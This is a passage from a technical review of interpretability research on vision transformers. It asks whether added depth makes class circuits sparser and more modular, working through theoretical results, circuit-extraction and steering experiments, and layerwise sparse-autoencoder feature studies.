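Each block of a transformer works on the output of the block before it, so a network with more blocks can carry out a longer chain of steps. If recognising an object takes several simple steps, a deep network might handle each with a few components, while a shallow network would need many components working at once. Most of the relevant theorems concern what a network can compute or how many examples it needs to learn, not the size or overlap of its circuits, so they don't by themselves show that depth makes circuits smaller or more separate.

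### Following a chain of lookups

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task called k-hop induction heads. The input is a sequence of letters. A hop starts at one letter, finds the most recent earlier copy of it, and moves to the letter after that copy. In their example, baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c.

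Eight hops seem to require eight steps in a row. But Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can do k hops, with one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k. For k = 8, that is 3 + 2 = 5 layers. Suppose the hops from position 40 lead through positions 33, 29, 25, 18, 14, 9, 6 and 2:

| Layer | What each token copies | Hops covered | Position stored at token 40 |
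|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The letter just before it | 0 | None |
| 2 | The position one hop away | 1 | 33 |
| 3 | The position stored at its one-hop destination | 2 | 29 |
| 4 | The position stored at its two-hop destination | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | The position stored at its four-hop destination | 8 | 2 |

Each layer after the second doubles the reach because all tokens do their lookups in parallel. When token 40 attends to token 29 in layer 4, token 29 already holds 18, the position two hops further on. Sixteen hops would take only one more layer.

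Assuming an unproven conjecture about parallel computing, Sanford and colleagues also showed that the number of layers has to grow with log k if the width times the number of heads is well below k. They note that depth loses its advantage once the width reaches the number of tokens, because a single token can then hold the whole input, and in their theory an MLP can compute any function of it. ViT-Base has 197 tokens and a width of 768, so a single token could hold one symbol per patch. It couldn't hold the full image, because each patch has 768 numbers, and a real MLP can't compute every function. The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out a benefit from depth in a ViT.

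Sanford and colleagues then trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with 0 to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate destinations in the proof, so in this case training did produce the compact solution.

The solution is compact, but it isn't modular. If a network uses this method for both 4 and 8 hops, it needs layers 1 to 4 for both tasks and layer 5 only for 8 hops. With one head per layer, the two circuits use five heads in total and share four of them, a Jaccard overlap of 0.8.

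### Functions made of small parts

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it consists of small functions that each depend on only a few variables, and if the number of these small functions grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs. Here is an example with eight inputs:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

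The function f has seven parts on three levels, and each part has two inputs. Danhofer and colleagues restate a 2017 theorem by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues about such functions. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters in the worst case to approximate a function of d inputs to within ε. A deep network with the same graph as the function needs on the order of dε⁻². For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, the network with one hidden layer needs 100 million parameters and the deep network needs 800, ignoring constant factors.

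The theorem assumes a deep network whose connections already match the structure of f. In a ViT, every MLP neuron receives all dimensions of the token's vector, so training would have to find the sparse structure. The theorem also compares a deep network with one that has a single hidden layer, so it doesn't show how 24 blocks would compare with 12. A network that matches the structure of f needs only three levels.

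Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The theory therefore applies widely, but compositional sparsity can't distinguish tasks that favour separate modules from tasks that don't. In *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), Poggio and colleagues note that addition is compositional but gains nothing from depth, whereas multiplication benefits from it. They add that it isn't clear why practical problems should belong to the class that benefits from depth.

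### Learning a hierarchy from examples

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies learning with artificial data generated by the random hierarchy model. In this model, each class can appear as any of m groups of s features. Each of those features can in turn appear as any of m groups of s smaller features, and so on for L levels. Groups that stand for the same feature are synonyms, like different drawings of an ear. No group stands for two different features.

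For example, with 8 classes, s = 2, m = 8 and L = 3, each input has 2³ = 8 features, and there can be 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, different inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed about this many training examples, where n_c is the number of classes:

P* = n_c mᴸ = 8 × 8³ = 4,096

Two-layer networks needed a number proportional to the total number of possible inputs, which Cagnetta and colleagues measured for L = 2.

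The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Synonyms all occur equally often with a given class, while other groups usually don't, so a network can identify synonyms from these frequencies. If each level has v features, the relative differences between groups are about (mᴸ/mv)^(−1/2). With P examples, the random error in the frequencies is about (P/(n_c mv))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c mᴸ. In the trained networks, swapping synonyms at level l stopped affecting the activations from layer l + 1 onwards, so the layers came to follow the hierarchy.

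Depth alone wasn't enough, however. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between groups of features and classes, sufficiently deep convolutional networks performed close to chance, even when trained on over 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples when trained in the "lazy" regime, in which they don't learn new features.

These findings come from experiments and approximate calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that, under mild conditions, an L-layer convolutional network can learn such data from roughly mᴸ examples if each layer trains separately. The bound for shallow networks remains unproven. Ren and colleagues' proof also uses a network that groups the inputs exactly as the hierarchy does. A ViT has no such built-in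 grouping, and *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) reports that convolutional networks with the right grouping improve faster than transformers on this kind of data.

Even a network that learns the hierarchy perfectly need not have separate circuits for its classes. All classes draw on the same lower-level features, so an efficient network would have one detector for each feature and use it for many classes. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) similarly show that ReLU networks on tasks resembling multi-task learning are biased towards structured representations that several contexts can reuse, rather than strictly modular ones. More hidden layers strengthen this bias. These networks are much simpler than a ViT, but the result is directly about how the number of layers affects modularity, and it points against the claim.

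### Why width gives features more room

A vector of width D can hold at most D feature directions at right angles. If a model represents more features than that, as in superposition, some directions must overlap. Two random directions have a typical overlap of 1/√D, which is 0.072 for ViT-Tiny (D = 192) and 0.036 for ViT-Base (D = 768). If 50 other features are active at the same strength, their combined interference is about √(50/D) of the feature's own strength, or 51% in Tiny and 26% in Base. Training can find arrangements with less interference than random ones, but more dimensions still allow features to overlap less.

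Doubling ViT-Base from 12 blocks to 24 doubles the number of heads and MLPs that write to the residual stream, but the stream still has 768 dimensions. If the extra blocks compute new features, the stream becomes more crowded. The number of MLP neurons also doubles, from 36,864 to 73,728, so more features could each have their own neuron even if the stream is no less crowded.

Circuits that share fewer neurons could be easier to separate, because removing a neuron used to recognize zebras would interfere less with recognizing fire engines. This assumes that a wider network learns about the same number of features. It might instead learn more features and use the extra neurons for them.

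### Connection costs and changing goals

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) simulated the evolution of small networks with eight input pixels. The networks had to decide whether the left and right halves of the input both contained certain patterns. A modular network could check each half separately and then combine the answers.

Clune and colleagues selected one group of networks for performance alone and the other for both performance and a low connection cost, which favoured shorter connections. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity Q was 0.18 without the connection cost and 0.42 with it. The best division of the network put the left and right inputs in different modules in 56% of trials with the cost and in none without it. Results were similar when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length. A separate search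 for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity found networks with perfect performance at both high and low modularity, so selection for performance alone did little to favour modular solutions.

In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that networks evolved on hierarchical tasks became hierarchical only when selection also penalized connections.

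ViT training often includes weight decay, which penalises squared weights rather than the number of connections. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal. A later neuron can receive it through two weights of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, or through a single weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. Weight decay therefore favours using both connections, even though a penalty per connection would favour using one.

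Another explanation, from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, is that modularity evolves when goals change but keep the same sub-goals. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, simulations with a constant goal usually produce non-modular networks, and even an initially modular network soon gains connections that make it fitter but less modular. When the goal switches between combinations of the same sub-goals, networks evolve a module for each sub-goal and quickly rewire the connections between modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later described this process in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

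Changing goals don't always increase modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets didn't increase it under any combination of parameters. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals produce modular structures if mutations multiply connection strengths, but not if they add to them. Gradient descent also adds its updates to the weights, but unlike mutations, these updates aren't random.

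A ViT usually trains on a fixed set of classes, which is closer to a constant goal than a changing one. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules arise because one network has to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, which may fit this case better. But a classifier has to do this whether it has 12 blocks or 24, so this explanation alone doesn't show why depth would affect modularity.

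### From expressing a solution to learning it

A 24-block ViT can compute anything that a 12-block ViT of the same width can, because the extra 12 blocks can output zeros and leave the residual stream unchanged. This includes both sparse, modular solutions and dense, entangled ones, so expressivity is no reason to expect training to produce a sparse one.

Training may also fail to find a solution that exists. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task that alternates k lookups in lists given in the input with k lookups in hidden lists that the network must learn. For example, the input may state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the network must have learned that a quarterback plays football.

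Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can solve the task if k is a power of two. They also proved a lower bound for statistical query learners, a common model of gradient descent in which the learner receives only averages over the data, with limited precision. If such a learner sees only examples with the full k steps, the number of examples or the computing time must grow exponentially with k. Intuitively, learning one hidden list helps little at first because the other unknown lists scramble the result.

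Adding easier examples to the training data removes this difficulty. With examples of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, gradient descent can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially. This works whether the examples are presented in order of difficulty or mixed together. Sanford and colleagues also trained their transformers on a mixture of short and long chains. The network and the final task are the same with or without the easier examples, so the difference comes from the training data.

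Danhofer and colleagues cite a more general limit from 1986. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every small Boolean circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs, even though each circuit is easy to represent. This limit concerns the worst case, and image recognition is clearly learnable. But successful training shows only that a network has found some solution, which may not be modular. Clune and colleagues found that a network can solve a modular task perfectly without being modular.

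### What to expect from depth and from width

| Theory | More blocks, same width | Greater width, same number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of steps | Compact solutions become possible once there are enough blocks; more blocks bring no further gain | Can replace depth if one token has room for the whole input |
| Hierarchical data | Helps until there are enough layers for the levels; classes still share lower-level features | Little effect once the network is wide enough |
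| Bias towards reuse | More sharing, less modularity | No clear prediction |
| Superposition | No extra room in the residual stream, possibly more crowding | Less interference, unless the network learns more features |
| Connection costs and changing goals | No effect unless the costs or goals also change | No effect unless the costs or goals also change |

If superposition is the main obstacle to separating circuits, separation should get easier as width increases from Tiny to Small to Base, which all have 12 blocks. Doubling the number of blocks at Base's width should help much less. If the number of steps matters most, the largest change should come at the depth where the network first has enough blocks for the task.

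That threshold could be well below 12 blocks. When Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to the small images of CIFAR-10, they assumed L = 3 was a reasonable number of levels but did not measure it. ImageNet may have more levels. But if it also has only a few, the standard 12-block models are already past the threshold, and any abrupt change would appear only in shallower networks.

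## Circuits extracted from single trained models

In theory, a ViT can learn either compact, separate circuits or large, entangled ones. To find out which it learns, researchers have extracted circuits from existing models, mostly with 12 blocks. Their results can show whether circuits are sparse and whether they overlap, which are the first two parts of the claim about depth.

### Class circuits made of connections

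The most direct evidence of sparsity comes from Vi-CD, the edge-by-edge search by Żukowska and colleagues. They applied it to a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and to OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP.

In the supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200, classified nearly all images of their class correctly. EAP-IG, the best of the gradient-based methods, needed roughly ten times as many edges to reach similar accuracy. Plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Results in OpenCLIP were similar.

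When a Vi-CD circuit has 5% of the model's edges, an EAP-IG circuit of similar accuracy has about 50%, so a researcher who used only EAP-IG might conclude that the model has no sparse circuits.

The accuracy figures cover only images of the circuit's own class. A circuit that predicted "zebra" for every image would score 100% on zebras, so high accuracy doesn't show that the circuit can distinguish zebras from horses. The number of classes the result covers is also unclear. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists pruning thresholds for only 20, nine of them dog breeds.

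Żukowska and colleagues then compared the circuits of different classes in OpenCLIP. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared many more edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the circuits for the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver circuit had most in common with the rifle and assault rifle circuits.

Separate groups of edges for dogs and for weapons would produce this pattern, but overlap that changes gradually from class to class would produce a similar one.

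### Different circuits for the same class

Vi-CD doesn't always find the same circuit for a class. Żukowska and colleagues ran it 20 times per class, each time with a different set of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share 75% to 89% of their edges. Two random circuits, each with 10% of the model's edges, would have an overlap of about 0.05.

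Each class also had a stable core of edges that appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Across the classes, this core made up 34.5% of the edges, presumably counting only those that appeared at least once, since each circuit contained under 10% of the graph. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both models.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to redundancy. Suppose heads A and B both send a later MLP a signal that the image contains stripes. When the search cuts the edge from A, B still supplies the signal, so the logit hardly changes and the search leaves A's edge out of the circuit. B's edge then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. If the search had tested B's edge first, it would have kept A's instead. A small difference between two sets of images could also determine which edge falls below the threshold.

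However, some of the variation comes from the choice of images. The overlap between runs rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the number of images from 8 to 128. If the overlap would keep rising with more images, part of the remaining disagreement is sampling error rather than redundancy. Measuring how complete each circuit is would also help to tell the two apart.

Redundancy makes small circuits less useful for auditing than their size suggests. Two circuits of 200 edges with an overlap of 0.7 together contain about 235 distinct edges, and further runs may find more. An auditor who disables one circuit may leave another that does the same job.

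This variation between runs also limits comparisons between classes. If the circuits for two dog breeds have an edge overlap of 0.6, they might be nearly as similar as circuits from two runs on a single breed. The same overlap would indicate a clear difference if repeated runs agreed perfectly.

### Steering as a causal check

If a circuit carries a particular behaviour, changing the signals in it should alter that behaviour and little else. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks on OpenCLIP. They extracted circuits for 13 words that often misled the model, including "orange" and "church".

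For each component in a circuit, they scaled its outputs to length one and computed the average difference v between images with and without the word. On new images, they reduced this direction in the component's output h:

h_steered = h − α · ReLU(c) · v, where c = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

c measures how much of v is present in h, and α sets the strength of the steering. With h = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, c is 3 and the result is (0, 1). With h = (−3, 1), c is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and h stays the same.

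| Text on the image | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength that reduced attack success by 90%, so the fall in attack success partly reflects that choice. The two accuracy columns are more informative. Against large or small words, steering restored most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by little more than a point. Against words along the border, it lowered clean-image accuracy by about seven points.

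They also steered equally large sets of edges outside the circuits. Attack success then fell only when the steering was strong enough to severely damage the model's accuracy, so the effect depends on which edges they steer.

The result was less clear in a second test, the RoCOCO benchmark, which inserts words for dangerous objects into captions and measures how often a model matches such a caption to a harmless image. Steering with OpenCLIP's circuits for three weapons reduced this rate from 11.7% to about 5%, with little or no loss in retrieving the right captions. But steering random edges also reduced it, to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement didn't require the weapon circuits.

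These tests show that the circuits carry signals that matter for the behaviour, but they can't show that a circuit is the smallest possible or the only one.

### Circuits made of concepts

The edges in Vi-CD circuits connect whole attention heads and MLPs. Such circuits can be hard to interpret because heads are often polysemantic (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 2025). Circuits made of sparse features can be easier to read. In a circuit that Chen and colleagues extracted for a photograph of a school bus, early features respond to colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid", later ones to wheels and windows, and the last ones to vehicles and school buses.

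Chen and colleagues trained CLTs on three Base-sized models: CLIP, a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, and DINO, which learned from images without labels. They built a weight-based circuit for each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, replaced the ten earlier features with the largest connection weights by their averages, and measured the accuracy:

| Model | Intact | Ten random features removed | Ten highest-weighted features removed |
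|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

CLIP lost 63% of its accuracy, the supervised ViT 37% and DINO 18%. Much of CLIP's ability to recognise a class therefore depends on ten features from a dictionary of 6,144. Removing random features changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points, and in CLIP accuracy rose, so small differences in this test probably mean little.

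The smaller drop in DINO might mean that DINO spreads its decisions over more features, or that other features take over when ten are missing. It might also mean that the CLT describes DINO less well. Chen and colleagues chose the dictionary size and the number of active features by testing settings on CLIP, then used the same settings for the other models.

The results also don't show how removing the features for one class affects other classes. If the ten features for "zebra" include a general detector for four-legged animals, removing them would also make the model worse at recognizing horses.

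A test on the WaterBirds dataset comes closer to measuring separation. Most waterbirds in its training images appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. Chen and colleagues found one circuit for images with water backgrounds and another for images with land backgrounds. They removed the features that appeared in only one circuit, reasoning that these reflect the background and that the shared features identify the bird.

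Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. Removing the same number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land to 0.22. CLIP's features for birds and backgrounds are therefore at least partly separable. With ordinary SAEs of the same dictionary size and number of active features, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose only to 0.53.

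For individual CLIP predictions, cross-layer transcoder (CLT) circuits were also 24.4% more faithful on average than sparse autoencoder (SAE) circuits. The dictionary researchers use thus partly determines how compact and separable a model's circuits appear.

*Inside the Visual Mind* presents ViSAE, a set of tools for finding concept circuits with SAEs. It includes 64,000 images for studying a ViT, and it names the SAE's features from a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts, which range from colours and edges to objects and actions. To trace a circuit in a CLIP ViT, the method sets one concept to zero in one layer, decodes the altered activation, runs the next block and measures which concepts become weaker. If removing "lights" weakens "bus", the circuit includes a link from "lights" to "bus".

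Editing concepts can also change a prediction. In one example from *Inside the Visual Mind*, CLIP classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird with 54% confidence. Setting the concepts "tree" and "rock" to zero changes the prediction to waterbird with 89% confidence, while doubling both raises the model's confidence in landbird to 94%. Across the WaterBirds dataset, such edits improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 48.2%.

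These edits show that a few background concepts can determine a prediction. The links between layers are also causal, because they come from interventions. But the method traces concepts for one image at a time, so it doesn't show how large the circuit for a whole class would be.

Chatzoudis and colleagues found sparsity in CLIP at the coarser level of whole blocks. They used a CLT to divide the final representation into contributions from the 12 blocks. Keeping only the four largest contributions preserved accuracy, and removing the largest one reduced it substantially. Those four blocks may depend on what the others compute, so the result doesn't show that CLIP could work with only four blocks.

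### Combining two circuits

If circuits are modular, combining two of them should give a network that can do both tasks. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with OpenCLIP and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each pair of classes, they formed eight unions of two class circuits, such as one for churches and one for parachutes, and tested them on images of both classes without further training. They report that the unions could still classify the images, and take this as a sign that the model uses separable mechanisms instead of entangled representations.

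*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion for Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that can answer questions about images. Zhou trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 21 of the model's decoder and selected two sets of features. Features in the "pattern" set were more active on one type of question than on others, and those in the "global" set were more active during complex reasoning than during plain captioning.

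In the main test, the model correctly answered 70.8% of multiple-choice questions about coloured shapes on a 4 × 4 grid. Strengthening the pattern set raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points, whereas intervening on both sets together lowered it by 1.71. On NLVR2, a benchmark with natural photographs, the first intervention raised accuracy by 2.54 points and the second lowered it by 6.29. Zhou concludes that the two sets interfere with each other.

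The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Żukowska and colleagues | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Image encoder with 12 blocks | Decoder of a vision-language model |
| Task | Recognising two classes of object | Answering questions about images |
| Parts combined | Edges throughout the network | SAE features in one layer |
| Intervention | Keep the union and corrupt the other edges | Change the strength of features in an otherwise intact model |

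The last difference matters most. In Zhou's experiment, each intervention changes the activation h as follows:

h′ = h + Σⱼ (λ − 1) zⱼ fⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, fⱼ is its direction, and λ is the scale. Zhou used λ = 2 for the pattern set, which doubles the features, and λ = 0.5 for the union, which halves them. Both values change the features by a factor of two, but in opposite directions.

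The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the two sets interfere. Setting the pattern features to zero changed 57% of the model's answers, so weakening them together with the global set could reduce accuracy even if the two sets were completely separate. A fairer test would double each set alone and then both together.

The effect on the grid questions was also unstable. The union lowered accuracy by 1.67 points with 600 questions but by only 0.62 points with 1,000. A control that shuffled which features belonged to the set lowered it by 0.67 points. The cosine similarity between the two sets' average contributions is more relevant to modularity. It was −0.33, which means the contributions point in partly opposite directions, so strengthening one would partly cancel the other.

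The success of the unions in OpenCLIP is also weak evidence, because adding edges to a circuit restores more of the clean signals and brings the network closer to the full model, which can already recognise both classes. A union could therefore work even if the two circuits were thoroughly entangled.

Żukowska and colleagues also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes. Most of the edges they found had appeared in circuits for both classes, and few had appeared in circuits for only one. This count is somewhat biased toward sharing, because an edge counted as part of a class if it appeared in any of that class's runs. Still, the result fits a common set of edges better than two separate modules.

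### Removing one function and testing another

A stricter test of modularity is to remove the circuit for one function and check whether another still works. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran this test on small networks they had trained. Each network received four images of shapes and had to identify the odd one out. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth did not.

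A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning only the combination. To test this, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to find the smallest subnetwork that could still judge "inside". If the network is modular, this subnetwork should do well when the answer depends on "inside" and badly when it depends on "touching". Removing it from the full model should leave a network that does well on "touching" and badly on "inside".

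This pattern often appeared in two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and in BERT-Small, a four-layer language model that did a similar task with sentences. The separation wasn't always complete. In ResNet50 models that had to judge both whether shapes touched and how many there were, a small subnetwork handled touching, but counting was spread more widely.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly initialised networks. Three of the original results, including the one for counting, did not differ significantly from those for the random networks. A trained mask can select useful weights even in an untrained network, so studies that train masks for ViTs need a similar control.

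Lepori and colleagues also trained ViTs with 6 and 12 layers, which might have allowed a comparison of depths, but they left ViTs out of the analysis because none reached the required 90% accuracy on any task. On the easiest task, the best 6-layer model reached 85% and the best 12-layer model 86%. On the other two, no ViT exceeded 54% (chance was 25%). The study shows that some trained networks contain separable subnetworks, but provides no evidence on whether ViTs do.

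### Why models with 12 blocks are not enough

For Base-sized ViTs, the evidence for sparse circuits is fairly strong, at least when researchers count edges and test each circuit only on its own class. The evidence that components form causal clusters is weaker. Circuits for related classes share more edges than circuits for unrelated ones, and researchers can suppress the influence of misleading words or backgrounds with limited harm to the model's other performance. But none of these studies measured how each component affects many classes and then tested whether the resulting clusters were clearer than those in shuffled data.

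Results from a single depth are also compatible with any trend with depth. If circuits contain 10% of the edges at 12 blocks, they might contain 5%, 10% or 20% at 24 blocks.

Combining the studies doesn't solve this problem, because Żukowska and colleagues count edges while Zhang counts nodes. Zhou intervened deeper in a network, at layer 21, but in a different kind of model, and did not measure the size of a complete circuit.

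Vi-CD can be extended to deeper models, but going from 12 to 24 blocks would require nearly eight times as much computation for the search. With the same width and number of heads, the 24-block model has nearly four times as many edges to test, and each test takes about twice as long.

Adding a single deeper model would not be enough to isolate the effect of depth either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing ten features harmed CLIP far more than DINO, although both are Base-sized. If a 24-block model differed from a 12-block model by a similar amount, the cause could be how each was trained rather than the number of blocks.

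## How features and their causal effects change from early to late layers

Several groups have trained SAEs on every block of a ViT and tracked how its features change with depth. Early features respond to colours and lines, and late ones to objects, classes and groups of classes. It is less clear that activations become sparser in later blocks, and some measurements show them becoming denser.

### From colours to objects

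*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* studies three Base-sized models: a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP, and DINOv2, which, like DINO, learned without labels. It uses TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer, with 200 features per layer labelled by hand, about 6,600 in all.

Raters, including 16 people with no background in interpretability, judged how easy features and neurons were to understand. They saw 640 examples per layer, with features and neurons mixed at random, and weren't told which was which. Features scored higher than neurons in every layer, but scores were lower in the middle of the network than at either end. Some features in the middle layers respond to the gap between two objects or to a picture's vanishing point, which people find hard to recognise.

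In the first layers, features respond to patterns within a single patch. One detects L-shaped corners but doesn't activate when the patch grid splits the corner. By layer 5 (counting from 0), one feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Features for whole objects and their parts become common in the later layers, and all three models show a similar progression.

Some early features resemble the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. The researchers drew synthetic curves at different angles and recorded how strongly each feature responded. In the second layer of the supervised ViT, each curve feature responds most strongly to one angle, and together the features cover all angles.

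Other features respond to a position in the image, regardless of what appears there. The researchers identified them by measuring how much a patch's position helps predict whether a feature is active. In early layers, these features cover particular rows, columns or single patches. In later layers, they cover larger, blurrier areas, probably because attention has mixed information from different positions.

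### Tracing a decision through the layers

The residual replacement model connects these features into circuits. It leaves out the attention heads and MLPs. The nodes are SAE features, plus the SAE's reconstruction error at each layer, and the edges connect neighbouring layers. Each feature's activation is an average over all tokens. The importance of an edge from feature u to feature d in the next layer is:

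importance(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the logit of the class minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose u is 5 on this image and its median is 1. If each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.2 to m, the importance is 0.2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 0.4.

The search starts in the last layer with the k features that matter most for the class. It then moves back one layer at a time to the first, keeping the k features in each layer with the greatest total importance for those already selected. An earlier approach instead ranks features by their effect on everything downstream, including features outside the circuit. The researchers also adapted LibraGrad, a method that corrects the noisy gradients of ViTs.

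| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, with neither improvement | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, with both improvements | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

These percentages measure faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images. Each one summarises circuits ranging from no features to all of them, so 94.1% isn't the faithfulness of a circuit small enough for a person to read. The gradient correction accounts for most of the improvement, which suggests that noisy gradients could make a ViT's circuits look less compact than they are.

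In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, with three features per layer, layers 0 to 5 mainly represent the colour green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and features for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines the colour and the shape, and it persists through the final layer. The curve features develop similarly, with colour contrasts in layer 0 contributing to a line detector in layer 1, which contributes to a curve detector in layer 2.

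Late features can also have narrow effects on the output. In the circuit for "freight car", a graffiti feature in layer 9 supports the prediction because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. The researchers ablated one such misleading feature in layer 9 for each of seven classes. The model became better at distinguishing real examples of a class from images that contain only the misleading cue (from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect). Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

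To see whether circuits become more class-specific, the researchers compared the 100 most important features per layer for pairs of images. They measured overlap with the Dice score (the number of shared features divided by the average size of the two sets) and subtracted the score expected by chance. The overlap rose in the later layers of all three models for images of the same class, but stayed low throughout for images of different classes.

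This is some of the clearest evidence that circuits become more class-specific towards the output. It also suggests that a circuit for a whole class needs many features in the early layers, where the selection differs from image to image, and fewer in the late layers. But the comparison can't show that the circuits for single images shrink, because each contains 100 features per layer by design.

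### Features that activate away from their cause

A feature can be active at one position because of something elsewhere in the image. In one image, CLIP's feature for "despair" is most active on a patch of bare floor, but the cause is spilled pills in another part of the picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for such cases in CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 blocks.

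Causal Feature Explanation uses an SAE trained at each layer and traces each feature's activation back to the patches responsible for it. It starts from one active feature and passes a relevance score backwards through the SAE's encoder and the ViT until every input patch has a share of the score.

One test started with a blank image and added the original patches one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. If the scores identify the cause, the feature's activation should return quickly. Across the layers, adding patches by score restored the activation faster than adding them by how active the feature was on each patch. The test is a causal check because it adds real patches, but a mostly blank image is an unusual input for the network.

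Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer and counted those whose cause lay elsewhere in the image from where the feature was active. There were few before layer 9, and all were active only on the CLS token, which has no position in the image. The share then rose sharply to a peak of about 14% at layer 22. Many of these features represent abstract or composite ideas, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

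With 100 features per layer, the standard error of a 14% share is about 3.5 percentage points. The rise from early to late layers is therefore probably real, but small differences between neighbouring layers could just be sampling error. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement. Even at the peak, about 86% of the features were active near their cause, so late layers still contain mostly local features.

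### Local and global information in late layers

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, replaced this kind of manual inspection with an automatic score. They took two crops of the same image, one shifted by one patch, and compared a feature's activations on the patches that appear in both. These patches contain the same pixels, so only their position and surroundings differ. A feature that detects fur should still activate on the same fur patches, while a feature that depends on the whole image may activate on different ones.

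Their Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) is the distance a feature's activation moves between two crops of an image, divided by the diagonal of the area the crops share, averaged over five images. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4 patches. If all of a feature's activation moved three patches to the right, its score for that image would be 3 / 18.4 = 0.16.

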